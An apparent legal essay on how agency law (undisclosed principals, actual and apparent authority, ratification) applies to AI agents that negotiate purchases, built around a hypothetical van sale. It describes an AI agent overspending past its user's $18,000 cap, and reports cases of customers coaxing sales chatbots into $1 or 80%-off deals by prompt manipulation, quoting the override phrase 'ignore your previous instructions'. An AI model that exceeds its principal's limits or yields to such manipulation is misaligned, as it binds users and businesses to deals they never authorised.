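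Ordinary commercial contracts seldom exclude a hidden principal by implication. In *Teheran-Europe v. Belton* (1968), the English judge Kenneth Diplock reasoned that an agent may assume the other side will deal with anyone he represents, unless the other side or the circumstances indicate otherwise. If the agent knows the other side would have refused, the law of deception mostly governs what follows. A contract for a used van is more like one for a cargo of coke than one for a portrait, because Ortiz wants his price and nothing about the sale depends on who will drive the van afterward.

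Standard clauses rarely change this. The seller in *MSH* relied on four, including a restriction on assigning the contract, a duty of confidentiality and an "entire agreement" clause, which limits the bargain to the signed document. Foxton thought they added little, even together.

The Court of Appeal had taken a similar view of a stronger clause in *Filatona Trading Ltd and others v. Navigator Equities Ltd and others* (2020). A shareholders' agreement for a Moscow venture named Lolita Danilina as an owner and was, by its terms, the parties' "complete and exhaustive agreement". She was a nominee for another investor, and the court let him enforce the agreement. His partner had always known about him, which made him a disclosed principal, and the judges thought only very clear words could exclude someone whom everybody knew to be the real party. But they also looked at clauses in general circulation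 that the parties could have adapted, including one in which a party warrants that it is "not the nominee or agent of any undisclosed principal" and accepts sole responsibility for performance. If Ortiz's form contained that clause and the real Sam signed it, Maya would probably not be a party to the contract and Sam alone would owe the $17,500.

### Defenses, set-off and the choice of whom to sue

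The doctrine would be unfair to Ortiz if Maya could come forward with better rights than Sam had. So Ortiz can use against Maya the defenses he had against Sam. For instance, if Sam had lied about his ability to pay, Ortiz could raise that lie against Maya too.

Set-off protects him in a similar way. It lets a person who owes money deduct what the other side owes him. Suppose that Sam, still not mentioning Maya, sells Ortiz her old roof rack for $900. Sam already owes Ortiz $300 from an earlier deal of his own, so Ortiz expects to pay only $600. Section 6.06 of the Restatement lets him pay Maya only that amount, even though the debt was Sam's and the roof rack was hers. Ortiz can deduct debts that Sam owed when they made the deal and any that Sam ran up before Ortiz learned that Sam was acting for someone else. After that, Ortiz has no reason to expect Sam's later debts to reduce what he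 owes.

American courts have disagreed about what happens when Ortiz has two people to sue. Under the older rule, he must choose one to take judgment against, and that judgment releases the other. Sargent and Rochvarg's *A Reexamination of the Agency Doctrine of Election* found this rule in the second Restatement and several states. The second Restatement released the principal only if the seller knew who she was when he obtained judgment against the agent. Massachusetts was harsher, according to LexPlug's summary of *Williams v. Investors Syndicate*, a 1951 decision. There, a final judgment against the agent barred a later claim against the principal even if the plaintiff had not known who the principal was when he sued.

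Sargent and Rochvarg argued that only payment should release the second debtor. Section 6.09 of the current Restatement takes the same position: a judgment against Sam leaves Maya liable until somebody pays it. This is fairer to a seller who sues the only buyer he knows about and then finds that buyer broke. But a state court with an older precedent may still apply the election rule, and English law retains it. In the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), Jonathan Sumption restated Lord Lloyd's five points and added that the third party "must irrevocably elect" whom to sue.

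### Why lawyers find the doctrine odd

A contract ordinarily gives rights and duties only to the people who made it, a principle lawyers call privity. Maya and Ortiz exchanged no promises. The Restatement's drafters admit in a comment to section 6.03, which Desai and Riedl quote, that the third party "does not manifest assent to an exchange with the principal". Sumption called the English rule an "anomalous legacy" of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century law that survives because of "its antiquity rather than its coherence". Singapore's Court of Appeal, quoted in *Implied Terms in Undisclosed Agency*, noted that other critics had attacked the doctrine severely.

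Many legal systems have no doctrine of the undisclosed principal. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, notes that some of them distinguish agents who act in the principal's name from agents who act in their own. Under article 2.2.4 of its *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, if the third party does not know that the agent is acting for someone else, the contract ordinarily affects only the agent and the third party. Under that rule, Sam, the agent, would owe Ortiz the money instead of Maya, the principal.

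Diplock defended the common-law rule by appealing to a kind of consent. He reasoned that most sellers will deal with anyone who pays, so they would not have objected to bringing in the principal. That is a plausible guess about sellers, but it does not show that they agreed, and Ortiz had no occasion to consider the question.

Lord Lloyd relied on commercial convenience instead. Without the doctrine, Ortiz would sue Sam, and Sam would then sue Maya, who owes him reimbursement for acting on her instructions. Letting Ortiz sue Maya directly takes one lawsuit instead of two. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen 2004) adds an economic defense of the doctrine based on which side can avoid an agent's mistakes more cheaply.

 

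The better argument is that Ortiz still has the buyer he chose and can also sue a second person, but this argument holds only if the buyer he chose exists.

### When Sam Reed is only a name

No reported decision appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI agent as of December 2026. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will "instinctively reach" for agency law when AI agents make contracts. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, likewise lists agency law first among the ways to attribute the acts of an AI that is more than a tool. The result for version C has to be derived from first principles.

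The tool approach doesn't need the doctrine, because a false name does not create a second person. The English Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in *King's Norton Metal v. Edridge, Merrett* (1897). A swindler ordered metal on the letterhead of "Hallam & Co.", a firm he had invented. The court held that the seller had contracted with whoever wrote the letters, because no Hallam & Co. existed. The seller could have undone the contract for fraud, but the contract stood until it did so.

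American commercial law takes a similar view of signatures on checks and promissory notes. Section 3-401 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a person sign with a machine and under "any name, including a trade or assumed name". The section doesn't govern the sale of a van, but it shows that signing by machine or under an assumed name is not new to the law.

Maya could object that the swindler chose his alias, whereas her software invented "Sam Reed" without telling her. That may matter to whether she behaved dishonestly, but it matters less to who the buyer is, because once the messages count as hers, there is nobody else Ortiz could have dealt with.

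On the analogy approach, Maya is an undisclosed principal. The software was buying for her, within the $18,000 limit she had authorized, so she owes Ortiz $17,500, as she does on the tool approach. But section 6.03 also makes the agent a party, and the software can't be one. The developer doesn't take the software's place under that section, because it never offered to buy the van. A court in a country that follows UNIDROIT's rule would have more trouble with the analogy, because if the contract affected only the agent and Ortiz, there would be no buyer.

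### Where the two approaches give different answers

Until Ortiz finds Maya, he has nobody identifiable to sue on either approach, but he can sue an unknown person and seek the provider's account records. California, for example, lets a plaintiff who doesn't know a defendant's name use a fictitious one and correct it later. On the tool approach, "Sam Reed" already refers to Maya, so Ortiz only has to correct the name. On the analogy approach, he has named an agent who does not exist and must add Maya as the principal.

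That could matter in a state that keeps the old election rule. If Ortiz wins a default judgment against "Sam Reed" and then traces Maya, Maya might argue that he has chosen the agent as his debtor and released her. A court should reject this argument because Ortiz only ever had one debtor, so he had no choice to make. Under the tool approach, the argument does not arise.

The tool approach and the analogy can lead to different results on set-off if the developer uses the same persona for many customers. Suppose that "Sam Reed" bought $300 worth of tires from Ortiz last month for a user named Priya, who never paid. Now "Sam Reed" sells Ortiz Maya's roof rack for $900. If Sam were real, he would owe the $300 himself, and Ortiz could deduct it from the $900. On the tool approach, Priya owes Ortiz $300 and Ortiz owes Maya $900, so he can't deduct Priya's debt from what he owes Maya. The analogy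 is more promising for Ortiz, because he believed he was dealing with the same Sam both times, and set-off exists to protect that belief. But allowing the deduction would make Maya pay a stranger's debt, and strictly there is no agent's debt to deduct, since software can't owe anything. If Maya had bought the tires herself under the same persona, Ortiz could set off her debt on either approach.

The analogy causes the most trouble with exclusion clauses. Suppose Ortiz's form contains the warranty against undisclosed principals and the software accepts it as "Sam Reed". If Sam were a real person, the clause would leave him as Ortiz's only debtor. But Sam is a persona, so a literal reading would exclude Maya and leave nobody liable, and a clause Ortiz added for his own protection would deprive him of the sale. On the tool approach, the clause does no harm, because Maya is herself the buyer,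 using the name Sam Reed, and not anyone's nominee.

A court using the analogy could avoid the absurd result by letting Ortiz waive the clause, or by reading it to exclude only principals who stand behind a real buyer. But it would be interpreting words that Maya never saw. *Generative Gap Filling* identifies this as a gap in agency law. The law attributes acts and authority, but it has no way to attribute the meaning of a clause to a principal who never read or contemplated it. A sensible start would be to read the clause as Ortiz reasonably understood it, since he wanted one answerable human buyer.

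In England, the choice also affects claims for careless statements. In the *Playboy Club* case, a London casino wanted a credit reference for a gambler and had an associated company request it without mentioning the casino. The bank carelessly gave a good reference, and the casino lost about £800,000. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed the casino no duty of care, although the casino was the company's undisclosed principal. So if Ortiz carelessly told "Sam Reed" that the van's brakes were new, treating Maya as an undisclosed principal would mean he owed her no duty of care for that statement. Under the tool approach, he made the statement to her. Under either approach, she could still sue on any promise in the contract.

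### The missing second debtor

Neither approach gives Ortiz a second person who owes him the $17,500, as he would have had with the real Sam. He loses nothing by this if he can find Maya and she can pay, because he can then recover the full price from her.

Suppose instead that Ortiz hands over the van on a promise of payment within a week, and Maya goes bankrupt. If her creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, Ortiz gets $1,750. A solvent Sam would have owed him the other $15,750. If Maya signed up with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, and Ortiz never finds her, he gets nothing, whereas a solvent Sam would have owed him the whole $17,500.

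Ortiz also loses a witness. The real Sam would know who had sent him and would want to say so, so that Maya would pay instead of him. In *MSH*, the court could rely on evidence from the person at CTW who had arranged the deal. Ortiz has to rely on the provider's logs, which may not identify the user and which the provider may not have kept.

The loss may be smaller than it seems, though. Rasmusen observes that agents are often too poor to cover a loss, or have fled or hidden their assets. If Sam had no money, he could have offered Ortiz little beyond his testimony. And if Ortiz keeps the van until he is paid, he can resell it if the money never arrives, losing only the difference in price and the effort of reselling. A second debtor matters most when the seller gives credit or performance takes months.

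### When the software says it has a client

In version B, Maya is an unidentified principal, so section 6.02 of the Restatement applies. If Sam were a real person, he would be a party to the contract alongside her unless he and Ortiz agreed otherwise.

English and Irish law are less likely to hold the agent liable. The Irish guide *Principal & Third Party* (legalguide.ie) explains that a third party who knows he is dealing with an agent and does not object has often shown that he is willing to rely on the unnamed principal alone. In other cases, a court infers that he relied on the agent's credit.

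Under the tool approach, Maya has claimed to be an agent for a client when she is the client. Schmaltz did the same thing in *Schmaltz v. Avery* (1851). He had signed a ship's charter as agent for an unnamed shipper, and an English court let him prove that he was the shipper. Ortiz has an easier case than Schmaltz did, because Ortiz wants to enforce the contract against Maya, who concealed her role.

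On the analogy approach, Maya is bound as principal, and again no one fills the agent's role. Section 6.04 of the Restatement addresses the reverse problem. Someone who contracts for a principal he knows does not exist ordinarily becomes a party himself. That rule works because a real person made the false claim, so it doesn't help when the principal exists but the agent doesn't.

Most of the differences between the approaches shrink in version B. Ortiz knows that he is dealing with someone's representative, so under section 6.06 he ordinarily could not deduct a real Sam's private debts from money he owed the client. The shared persona therefore makes no difference to set-off. The old election rule is not a problem for him either, since Sargent and Rochvarg report that courts could enter judgment against both the agent and a principal of this kind. A clause denying that any undisclosed principal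 exists would not fit a contract with someone who has just said that he has a client.

It still matters that there is no real Sam for Ortiz to collect from, unless Ortiz had already agreed that Sam wouldn't be liable. If the messages say that Sam is acting "as agent only, with no personal liability", and Ortiz accepts, then even a real Sam would owe him nothing. Ortiz has chosen to rely on a buyer he can't identify. He can still protect himself by asking for the client's name or by insisting on payment before he hands over the keys, and in version B he at least knows there is a client to ask about.

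## When the AI exceeds its instructions: actual and apparent authority

In the original example, the software ignored Maya's $18,000 limit and agreed to $21,500. A court that reasons by analogy with a human agent has to ask whether the software had actual authority to agree to that price. If it didn't, the court has to ask whether it had apparent authority, which depends on what the counterparty reasonably believed because of something the principal did.

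If the software had neither actual nor apparent authority, a court would not reduce the price to the $18,000 Maya had approved, because nobody offered Ortiz that price and he never accepted it. Maya and Ortiz have no contract unless another rule binds her or she adopts the deal later.

### What Maya's instruction authorized

Section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement gives an agent actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to act that way, and his belief accords with what she has communicated to him. It is doubtful whether software believes anything, but section 2.02 lets a judge interpret a prompt without settling that question. Unless the agent knows what the principal meant, the judge reads her words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

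Maya's limit of "at most $18,000" leaves little to interpret, so no reasonable agent could think she wanted to pay $21,500, however good the van. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a chapter from an online textbook, gives a more extreme example. A shop owner gives an assistant $5 to fetch a coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the owner's account so that there will always be coffee. The purchase serves the owner's goal in a way, but the assistant probably had no actual authority to make it.

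Few instructions cover everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". An agent whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account. Maya's software could likewise arrange a time to collect the van. In Riedl and Desai's example, the principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows $100 for it. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the mail has been unreliable lately. A human agent who spends $150 has exceeded his authority and owes the principal the extra $50, but Maya's software can't repay her anything.

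Implied authority has limits that matter for software that clicks through other people's terms. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which Open Casebook reprints, Frank Koricic signed the papers when his elderly mother entered a nursing home. One was an arbitration agreement, marked at the top as not a condition of admission. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the papers required for admission, but not the optional arbitration agreement.

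By the same reasoning, an AI agent told to buy a water filter could accept the terms every buyer must accept, but not an optional service plan. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, describes a harder case in which a shopping agent buys an equivalent replacement whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The subscription may be compulsory for that product, but if the shop also sold a filter without one, the agent didn't need to agree to it.

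### Vague prompts, settings and defaults

Many instructions are less clear than Maya's. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* gives the example of a request to reorder "the usual printer toner". It is unclear whether the software may buy a premium substitute if the usual item is out of stock, use an unfamiliar merchant, or pay for faster shipping. The user probably hadn't considered these choices before the bill arrived.

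Suppose Maya had written that she would "like to spend about $18,000". That would probably authorize $18,400 but not $21,500. If she had written "get me that van" and named no figure, the software would have had much more discretion over the price. The court in *Koricic* explained that someone who delegates a task without specific directions also delegates reasonable decisions about the details. The software would then have had actual authority to agree to $21,500 if vans like Ortiz's sell for about that much. So a vague prompt makes it more likely that the user has to pay.

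Actual authority doesn't cover every choice the software might make. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. They point out that after a bird flu outbreak, an agent buying groceries has to weigh a high price against going without a staple. A loyal human agent who was unsure would ask. Because section 2.02 takes the duty of loyalty into account, the purchase is harder to defend as authorized if the AI agent could have quickly asked first.

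Frankfurt Kurnit, another law firm, says a user can also give express authority through an explicit setting or permission toggle. It adds that a user who has repeatedly let the software perform a category of tasks without intervening may have given implied authority for more of the same. If Maya's software had overspent by a few hundred dollars on each of her last three purchases and she had paid without complaint, she would find it harder to insist on the exact limit, though those payments still would not imply authority for $3,500.

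The settings may conflict with the prompt. Suppose Maya's account allows purchases of up to $25,000 because the developer chose that figure as the default. Her prompt should prevail because it is specific to this purchase and she wrote it herself. If she never opened the settings page, leaving the default unchanged communicated very little. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), draws a similar distinction for the protocols that connect AI agents to other systems. The protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not the legal authority under which it acted.

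Developers also give their software standing instructions that users never see. One might tell the software to treat every budget as flexible by up to 20 percent. The software would then treat Maya's limit as $21,600. If it spent that much, it would be following the developer's instructions, but actual authority has to come from the principal, who is Maya. A human buyer who overspent because somebody else told him to would have no authority from her either. The answer might change if the developer had explained the 20 percent rule when Maya signed up and she had agreed to it.

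Ortiz would also have trouble proving actual authority. In *Koricic*, the nursing home had to prove Frank's authority because it was relying on it. Ortiz would likewise have to prove the content of a prompt he has never seen. According to Fortune (2026), each company involved in an AI agent's purchase can verify only its own part, so none of them can show that the agent stayed within the limits of its task. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain AI agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority. Better records would settle more disputes, but here they would show that Maya wrote "at most $18,000". Ortiz would then lose on actual authority and would need a rule based on what he could see.

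### What makes authority apparent

That rule is apparent authority, and under section 2.03 Ortiz has to show that he reasonably believed the negotiator had authority to act for Maya, and that his belief is traceable to a "manifestation" by Maya, meaning something she said or did. If he can, her private limit doesn't matter.

The negotiator's own assurances can't serve as the manifestation. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The instruction also requires the other side to have relied on the appearance to its detriment, which section 2.03 does not. If Maya disowned the deal an hour later, before Ortiz had acted on it, he could still win under the Restatement but would probably lose under the instruction.

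DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* explains that under the current Restatement a principal can make a manifestation without a statement, by putting an agent in a position that customarily carries certain powers. Her example dates from 1928, when the drafters of the first Restatement argued about a grocery owner who appoints a manager and privately forbids him to buy sugar. The manager buys some anyway from a supplier who doesn't know about the ban. Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, thought the owner should not have to pay, but his colleague Warren Seavey disagreed. Seavey's answer follows easily from the current definition, because grocery managers customarily buy sugar and the owner made this man a manager.

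In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (Young, 2006), the federal district court in Massachusetts considered how much an email address proves. Albert Arillotta emailed the railroad company CSX from a recoveryexpress.com address and offered to buy old railcars for scrap. CSX let him have the railcars and sent invoices for $115,757.36, but his check bounced. CSX then sued Recovery Express, which said that Arillotta had never worked there. He belonged to a different company that shared Recovery Express's offices and, apparently, its email system.

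Young ruled for Recovery Express. CSX knew of nothing the company had done except issue the email address, and if that were enough, every employee "down to the night watchman" could bind a company to the same contracts as its president. The shared street address and phone number didn't count, because CSX had learned of them from Arillotta. Young described the lawsuit as an attempt by CSX to shift "the consequences of its own gullibility", and thought that anyone about to hand over $115,000 of goods to a stranger should first ask whether he has authority.

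### When the software writes as Maya

In version A, the messages came from Maya's own account, which she had connected to the software so that it could write to sellers. *CSX* doesn't help her much, because many people share a company's email domain, but usually only one person controls a personal account. Ortiz could therefore reasonably assume that Maya had sent the messages or allowed them. If the software had written from her work address, *CSX* would help her employer show that it wasn't buying a van.

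A marketplace profile is even better evidence. If Maya set it up with her name, her photograph and reviews from earlier sellers, she has told its readers that messages from the profile are hers.

A payment card gives Ortiz only limited help, because Maya gives the software her card number privately and he learns of it only if the software pays him something, such as a $500 deposit. But Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that if a consumer provides credentials so that an agent can make payments, US payment law presumes that a transfer is authorized even when the agent exceeds what she intended. For credit cards, apparent authority is enough to authorize a charge, though the cardholder can dispute a purchase if she has not accepted the goods or the seller has not delivered them as agreed. These rules help decide whether Maya can get her $500 back, but not whether she owes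 the other $21,000.

Section 2.03 is hard to apply to Version A because it requires Ortiz to have believed that the negotiator had authority to act for Maya, when he believed that the negotiator was Maya. Read literally, the rule would give him less protection the more convincingly the software imitated her. A court would probably avoid this result by reasoning that if he thought Maya herself had agreed, he also thought that whoever sent the message was entitled to commit her.

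If a court adopted the literal reading, Ortiz could rely on estoppel, a doctrine that stops people from denying an impression they created. Under section 2.05, he need only have believed that the purchase was on Maya's account, which he did. He must also have changed his position to his detriment, for instance by turning away another buyer. And Maya must have caused his belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Ortiz should easily meet this last requirement, because Maya let a program write to strangers in her name.

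### When "Sam Reed" has a client

In version B, Ortiz did believe that Sam was acting for someone, which is the kind of belief section 2.03 describes. But he got that belief from Sam. He had never heard of Maya or seen anything she had done.

Under the reasoning in *CSX*, that is fatal. Justia's *CNE Direct, Inc. v. Blackberry Corp* (2016) summarizes a similar case from the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. CNE agreed to buy BlackBerry phone parts from an intermediary, which then failed to supply them at the agreed price. CNE also sued BlackBerry, arguing that the intermediary had authority to bind BlackBerry. The court ruled for BlackBerry on both actual and apparent authority.

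Ortiz can draw an important distinction because Maya sent her software out to negotiate, whereas Recovery Express had not given Arillotta any job. People who negotiate a purchase for someone else can usually agree on a price. Ortiz could argue that if Maya put the software in that position, Sam's statement that he had a client accurately reported something she had done. The argument is respectable, but no court appears to have considered it for an AI agent. Ortiz would have a much stronger case if the marketplace had marked the account, at Maya's request, as that of an authorized buyer's representative.

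Ortiz would have a much weaker case if Sam had disclosed its limit, for example by writing, "My client has capped me at $18,000, but let's say $21,500." He could not then reasonably believe that Sam had authority to pay $21,500. Estoppel wouldn't help him either, because section 2.05 protects only a person who was justifiably misled.

### The hidden principal and the forbidden cigars

Ortiz can't rely on apparent authority in version C. He thought Sam was buying the van for himself, so he had no belief about whether Sam could act for anyone else. Section 2.05 doesn't apply for the same reason, since he didn't think the purchase was on Maya's account. Section 6.03, which normally makes an undisclosed principal a party, applies only if the agent had actual authority. Under these rules alone, Maya would not be bound.

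The English Queen's Bench dealt with this problem in *Watteau v. Fenwick*, decided in 1892 and reported in 1893. Humble had sold his beerhouse in Stockton-on-Tees to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his name still over the door and on the license. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and supplied everything else themselves. For some years he nevertheless bought cigars and Bovril on credit from Watteau, who had never heard of the brewers. When Watteau found out about them, he sued them for the price.

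The brewers' lawyer argued that the brewers had never held Humble out as their agent, so Watteau had to prove that they had actually authorized him to buy cigars. Alfred Wills, who wrote the judgment, disagreed. He held that once the brewers turned out to be the real principal, they were liable for everything "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever they had told Humble privately. He reasoned that otherwise a secret limit on the agent's authority would defeat the seller's claim whenever the principal was hidden. He compared the brewers to a sleeping partner, who is liable for the active partner's ordinary dealings.

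Few English cases have been criticised as harshly as this one. Rogers, in *A Case harshly treated*, reports that critics attacked the comparison with partners and said the judges had overlooked an 1883 decision that pointed to the opposite result. Thomas Bingham, then an English trial judge, wrote in 1984 that he would be "extremely wary of applying this doctrine, if it exists". In 1990, an appeal judge in British Columbia found it "astonishing" that the case was still "disturbing the peace of mind of trial judges", and said it was not part of the province's law. Rogers nevertheless thinks the judges reached the right result for poor reasons.

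Of the defenses of *Watteau* that Rogers reports, George Cohen's is the best. Cohen argues that if the case had gone the other way, a hidden principal could hire agents with no money, disown their contracts as unauthorized and secretly split the goods with them. Software makes this easier, because "Sam Reed" has no money, needs no share of the goods and can't give evidence about who sent him. Even if Maya is honest, a rule that let her rely on a secret limit would let dishonest principals do the same.

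American law kept the result but explained it differently. The second Restatement, published in 1958, treated cases like *Watteau* as examples of "inherent agency power", which an agent had simply because he was an agent. DeMott argues that this label gave no reason for holding the principal liable and invited bad decisions. She cites an Indiana case from 2000 in which a company had to honor a deal its president had made, even though the other side knew that similar deals had needed the board's approval. The current Restatement dropped the idea. *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority by the Restatement (Third)*, by Crespi, called the change "an incomplete solution" while it was still in draft. For hidden principals, the drafters replaced inherent agency power with section 2.06, which has two parts.

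Under the first part, Maya is liable if she has notice of the software's conduct and of the risk that others will change their position because of it, but doesn't take reasonable steps to tell them the facts. Ortiz must also have justifiably changed his position to his detriment. Suppose the software sends Maya an alert that it has agreed to pay $21,500. She reads it but does nothing for three days, and in that time Ortiz turns away another buyer. The first part covers this case. Her liability is more debatable if she never opened the alert, though someone who asks software to spend $18,000 for her has reason to check her messages.

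The second part applies regardless of what Maya knew. It prevents a hidden principal from relying on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what the counterparty would reasonably have believed it to be if he had known about the principal. So a court has to ask whether Ortiz, had he known that Sam was buying for Maya, would reasonably have thought Sam could agree to $21,500. If that is close to the going rate, he probably would have, because people who send someone to haggle usually let him close the deal. At $40,000 for the same van, he would have had reason to doubt it.

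Maya could reply that her limit didn't reduce the software's authority because it was there from the start, but so was the brewers' ban on cigars. Her better reply is that she sent an agent on a single errand. Humble ran a business for years, and the manager in the sugar example had a whole shop to stock. Suppliers know roughly what such people may buy, but the usual authority of an agent sent to buy one van is much less settled. Still, nothing in section 2.06 limits the rule to managers of businesses, so on ordinary facts Ortiz should win.

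English law protects him less reliably. *Watteau* is apparently still good law, but a judge who shared Bingham's doubts would look for a reason not to apply it.

### The $21,500 under each rule

The table assumes that Ortiz knew nothing about Maya's limit and that the price was plausible for the van.

| Is Maya liable on the $21,500 deal? | A: writes as Maya | B: "Sam Reed", for an unnamed buyer | C: "Sam Reed", for himself |
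|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | No | No | No |
| Apparent authority (2.03) | Probably | Uncertain, unless Ortiz saw something from Maya | No |
| Estoppel (2.05) | Yes, if Ortiz changed his position | Possibly, if she carelessly caused his belief and he changed his position | No |
| Hidden principal (2.06) | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably |
| Tool approach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Version B produces a strange result. Section 2.06 covers only a principal whose existence is hidden, so Ortiz has a weaker case when the software discloses that it has a client than when it falsely claims to have none. A court could correct this by accepting his argument that Maya put the software in a negotiator's position. Otherwise, at least when the software overspent, users would do better under the analogy if it disclosed that it had a client but never named them.

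On the tool approach, the court asks how a reasonable seller would have understood the messages, not whether the AI had actual or apparent authority. A reasonable seller would take "agreed, $21,500" as agreement to that price.

The two approaches also differ when Ortiz knows about the limit. If Sam says that a client has capped him at $18,000 and then offers $21,500, he lacks apparent authority to make the higher offer. If Sam is instead treated as Maya's tool, Maya has announced a budget and then exceeded it, as buyers often do when they haggle, and the contract stands. The tool approach is therefore harsher on users whose software reveals their limits and then exceeds them.

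### Bargains that customers coax out of chatbots

Businesses also use AI to sell, in which case the business is the user and the customer is the counterparty. In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website. Futurism reports that someone got the chatbot to accept $1 for a 2024 Tahoe and to add that this was "a legally binding offer — no takesies backsies". The dealership did not honor the deal.

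The dealership didn't have to sell the car for a dollar. Putting the chatbot on its site was a manifestation that the chatbot could at least answer questions about its cars. But the user, Chris Bakke, had no reasonable belief that it could sell him one for a dollar. According to The Decoder, he had told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and dictated the line about a binding offer himself. The head of the company that supplied the chatbot told reporters that people had been "at it for hours", according to Gizmodo.

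A claim like this can fail even if the price is not absurd. The Decoder describes another user, Colin Fraser, who got the chatbot to cut the price of a Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and add a weekend at a resort. A real salesperson might give a discount of about 7 percent. But Fraser got it by pretending to be a manager at the dealership and telling the chatbot what to offer, so he knew that no manager had approved the price.

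*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa's article in a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a more recent case from Britain, described in a February 2026 social media post. A small business's chatbot had no authority to give discounts, but a customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create one and keep raising it to 80 percent, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout system rejected the code. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner canceled the order and returned the deposit.

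Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct makes this an easy case but argues that apparent authority should normally bind a business to what its chatbot promises. The business chooses the chatbot, sets its limits and can monitor it, while a customer has no way to check which promises the chatbot may make. This argument is convincing for an ordinary customer who asks an ordinary question, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* reached a similar result on different legal grounds. The argument doesn't help someone who has already watched the checkout reject the code, because the checkout also belonged to the business and its refusal was a plain sign that the discount was not valid.

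Hinojosa goes too far, though, in arguing that businesses should not be able to rely on standard disclaimers. A disclaimer on a page the customer never opened should make no difference. But if the chat window itself says that the assistant can't change prices, a customer who reads that and then negotiates an 80 percent discount will struggle to show that he reasonably believed the assistant could grant it. Section 2.03 protects only reasonable beliefs, and what the business told him helps determine whether his belief was reasonable.

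### Whether hiding the AI makes reliance more reasonable

Now suppose that the British shop had called its chatbot "Dana from Sales". A customer who thinks he is writing to an employee has better reason to believe an unusual offer. Employees generally know what they may give away and could lose their jobs for giving away more, so if Dana agrees to 30 percent off after some haggling, he will assume she has probably checked. A customer who can see that he is dealing with a chatbot may well have heard about the $1 Tahoe and so have more reason to doubt the offer. *Agency reimagined* (2026), by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, accepts that people who deal with an AI agent may reasonably take it for a person with authority to act.

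The name also helps the customer show a manifestation by the shop. By presenting "Dana from Sales", the shop told the public that somebody holds a sales position, and people in sales can usually agree on prices. The shop could hardly argue that the customer should have allowed for the weaknesses of a chatbot when it had told him there wasn't one. So a business that hides its AI makes itself easier to bind, at least if it chose the disguise.

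The point is weaker against Maya. If she told her software to call itself Sam Reed, Ortiz's extra confidence is traceable to her. If the software made up the name itself, a court following the agency analogy might treat the disguise as the agent's own act, which can't create apparent authority. Ortiz would answer that Maya chose a product that deals under human names and let it act on its own. That answer is fair if the developer advertised the feature, but less so if Maya didn't know about it.

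Concealment makes the most difference when an offer is generous but believable. A human name on the chat window would not have helped Bakke, because no reasonable buyer would believe that a dealer was selling a new Tahoe for a dollar. CSX was dealing with a real man and still lost, because it should have asked what authority he had. A customer who types "ignore your previous instructions" to "Dana from Sales" can't credibly claim to have believed Dana was a person.

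## When the user adopts the deal afterwards: ratification

Maya may want to keep the van even if the software had no authority to agree to $21,500. If she adopts the purchase, the law treats it as though she had authorized the price from the start. Lawyers call this ratification. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, which the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), defines it as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another".

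Ortiz can use ratification to hold Maya to a price she had forbidden, and Maya can use it to hold Ortiz to a sale he regrets. Ortiz needs it most in version B, where he has seen nothing from Maya that would give the software apparent authority. Maya needs it most in version C, because Section 2.06 makes a hidden principal liable for some unauthorized deals, but its text gives her no right to enforce them.

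### What counts as adopting a deal

Maya can ratify the deal in words, for instance by telling the software "fine, keep it", or through conduct that would make sense only if she consented. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit repeated a Restatement example in which a car salesman who has no permission to speak publicly for his dealership defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies what he said by congratulating him on the appearance. In *Khaghan v Mehdizadeh*, a New York court held that a trustee had ratified a sale when he texted "great news on the sale" and "Mazel Tov", took the proceeds and did not object.

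According to DeMott's *Ratification*, Maya's approval can take effect in the United States even if she never tells Ortiz about it. German law would require her to tell either Ortiz or the agent.

Under section 4.06, a ratification binds the user only if she knew the material facts or chose to go ahead without knowing them. The price is plainly a material fact.

Under section 4.07, she also has to adopt the whole contract or none of it. She can't keep the van and set the price at $18,000, because Ortiz never agreed to sell for that. DeMott adds that someone who ratifies a contract becomes answerable for whatever the agent said to obtain it. If the software falsely told Ortiz that the van was for a children's charity, Maya becomes answerable for that false statement when she ratifies the purchase.

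The other conditions are seldom a problem for an individual buyer. She must have legal capacity when she ratifies (section 4.04), and she must ratify before events make it unfair to bind Ortiz (section 4.05). If she leads him to think she has approved the deal and he turns away another buyer as a result, section 4.08 can prevent her from denying that she ratified it.

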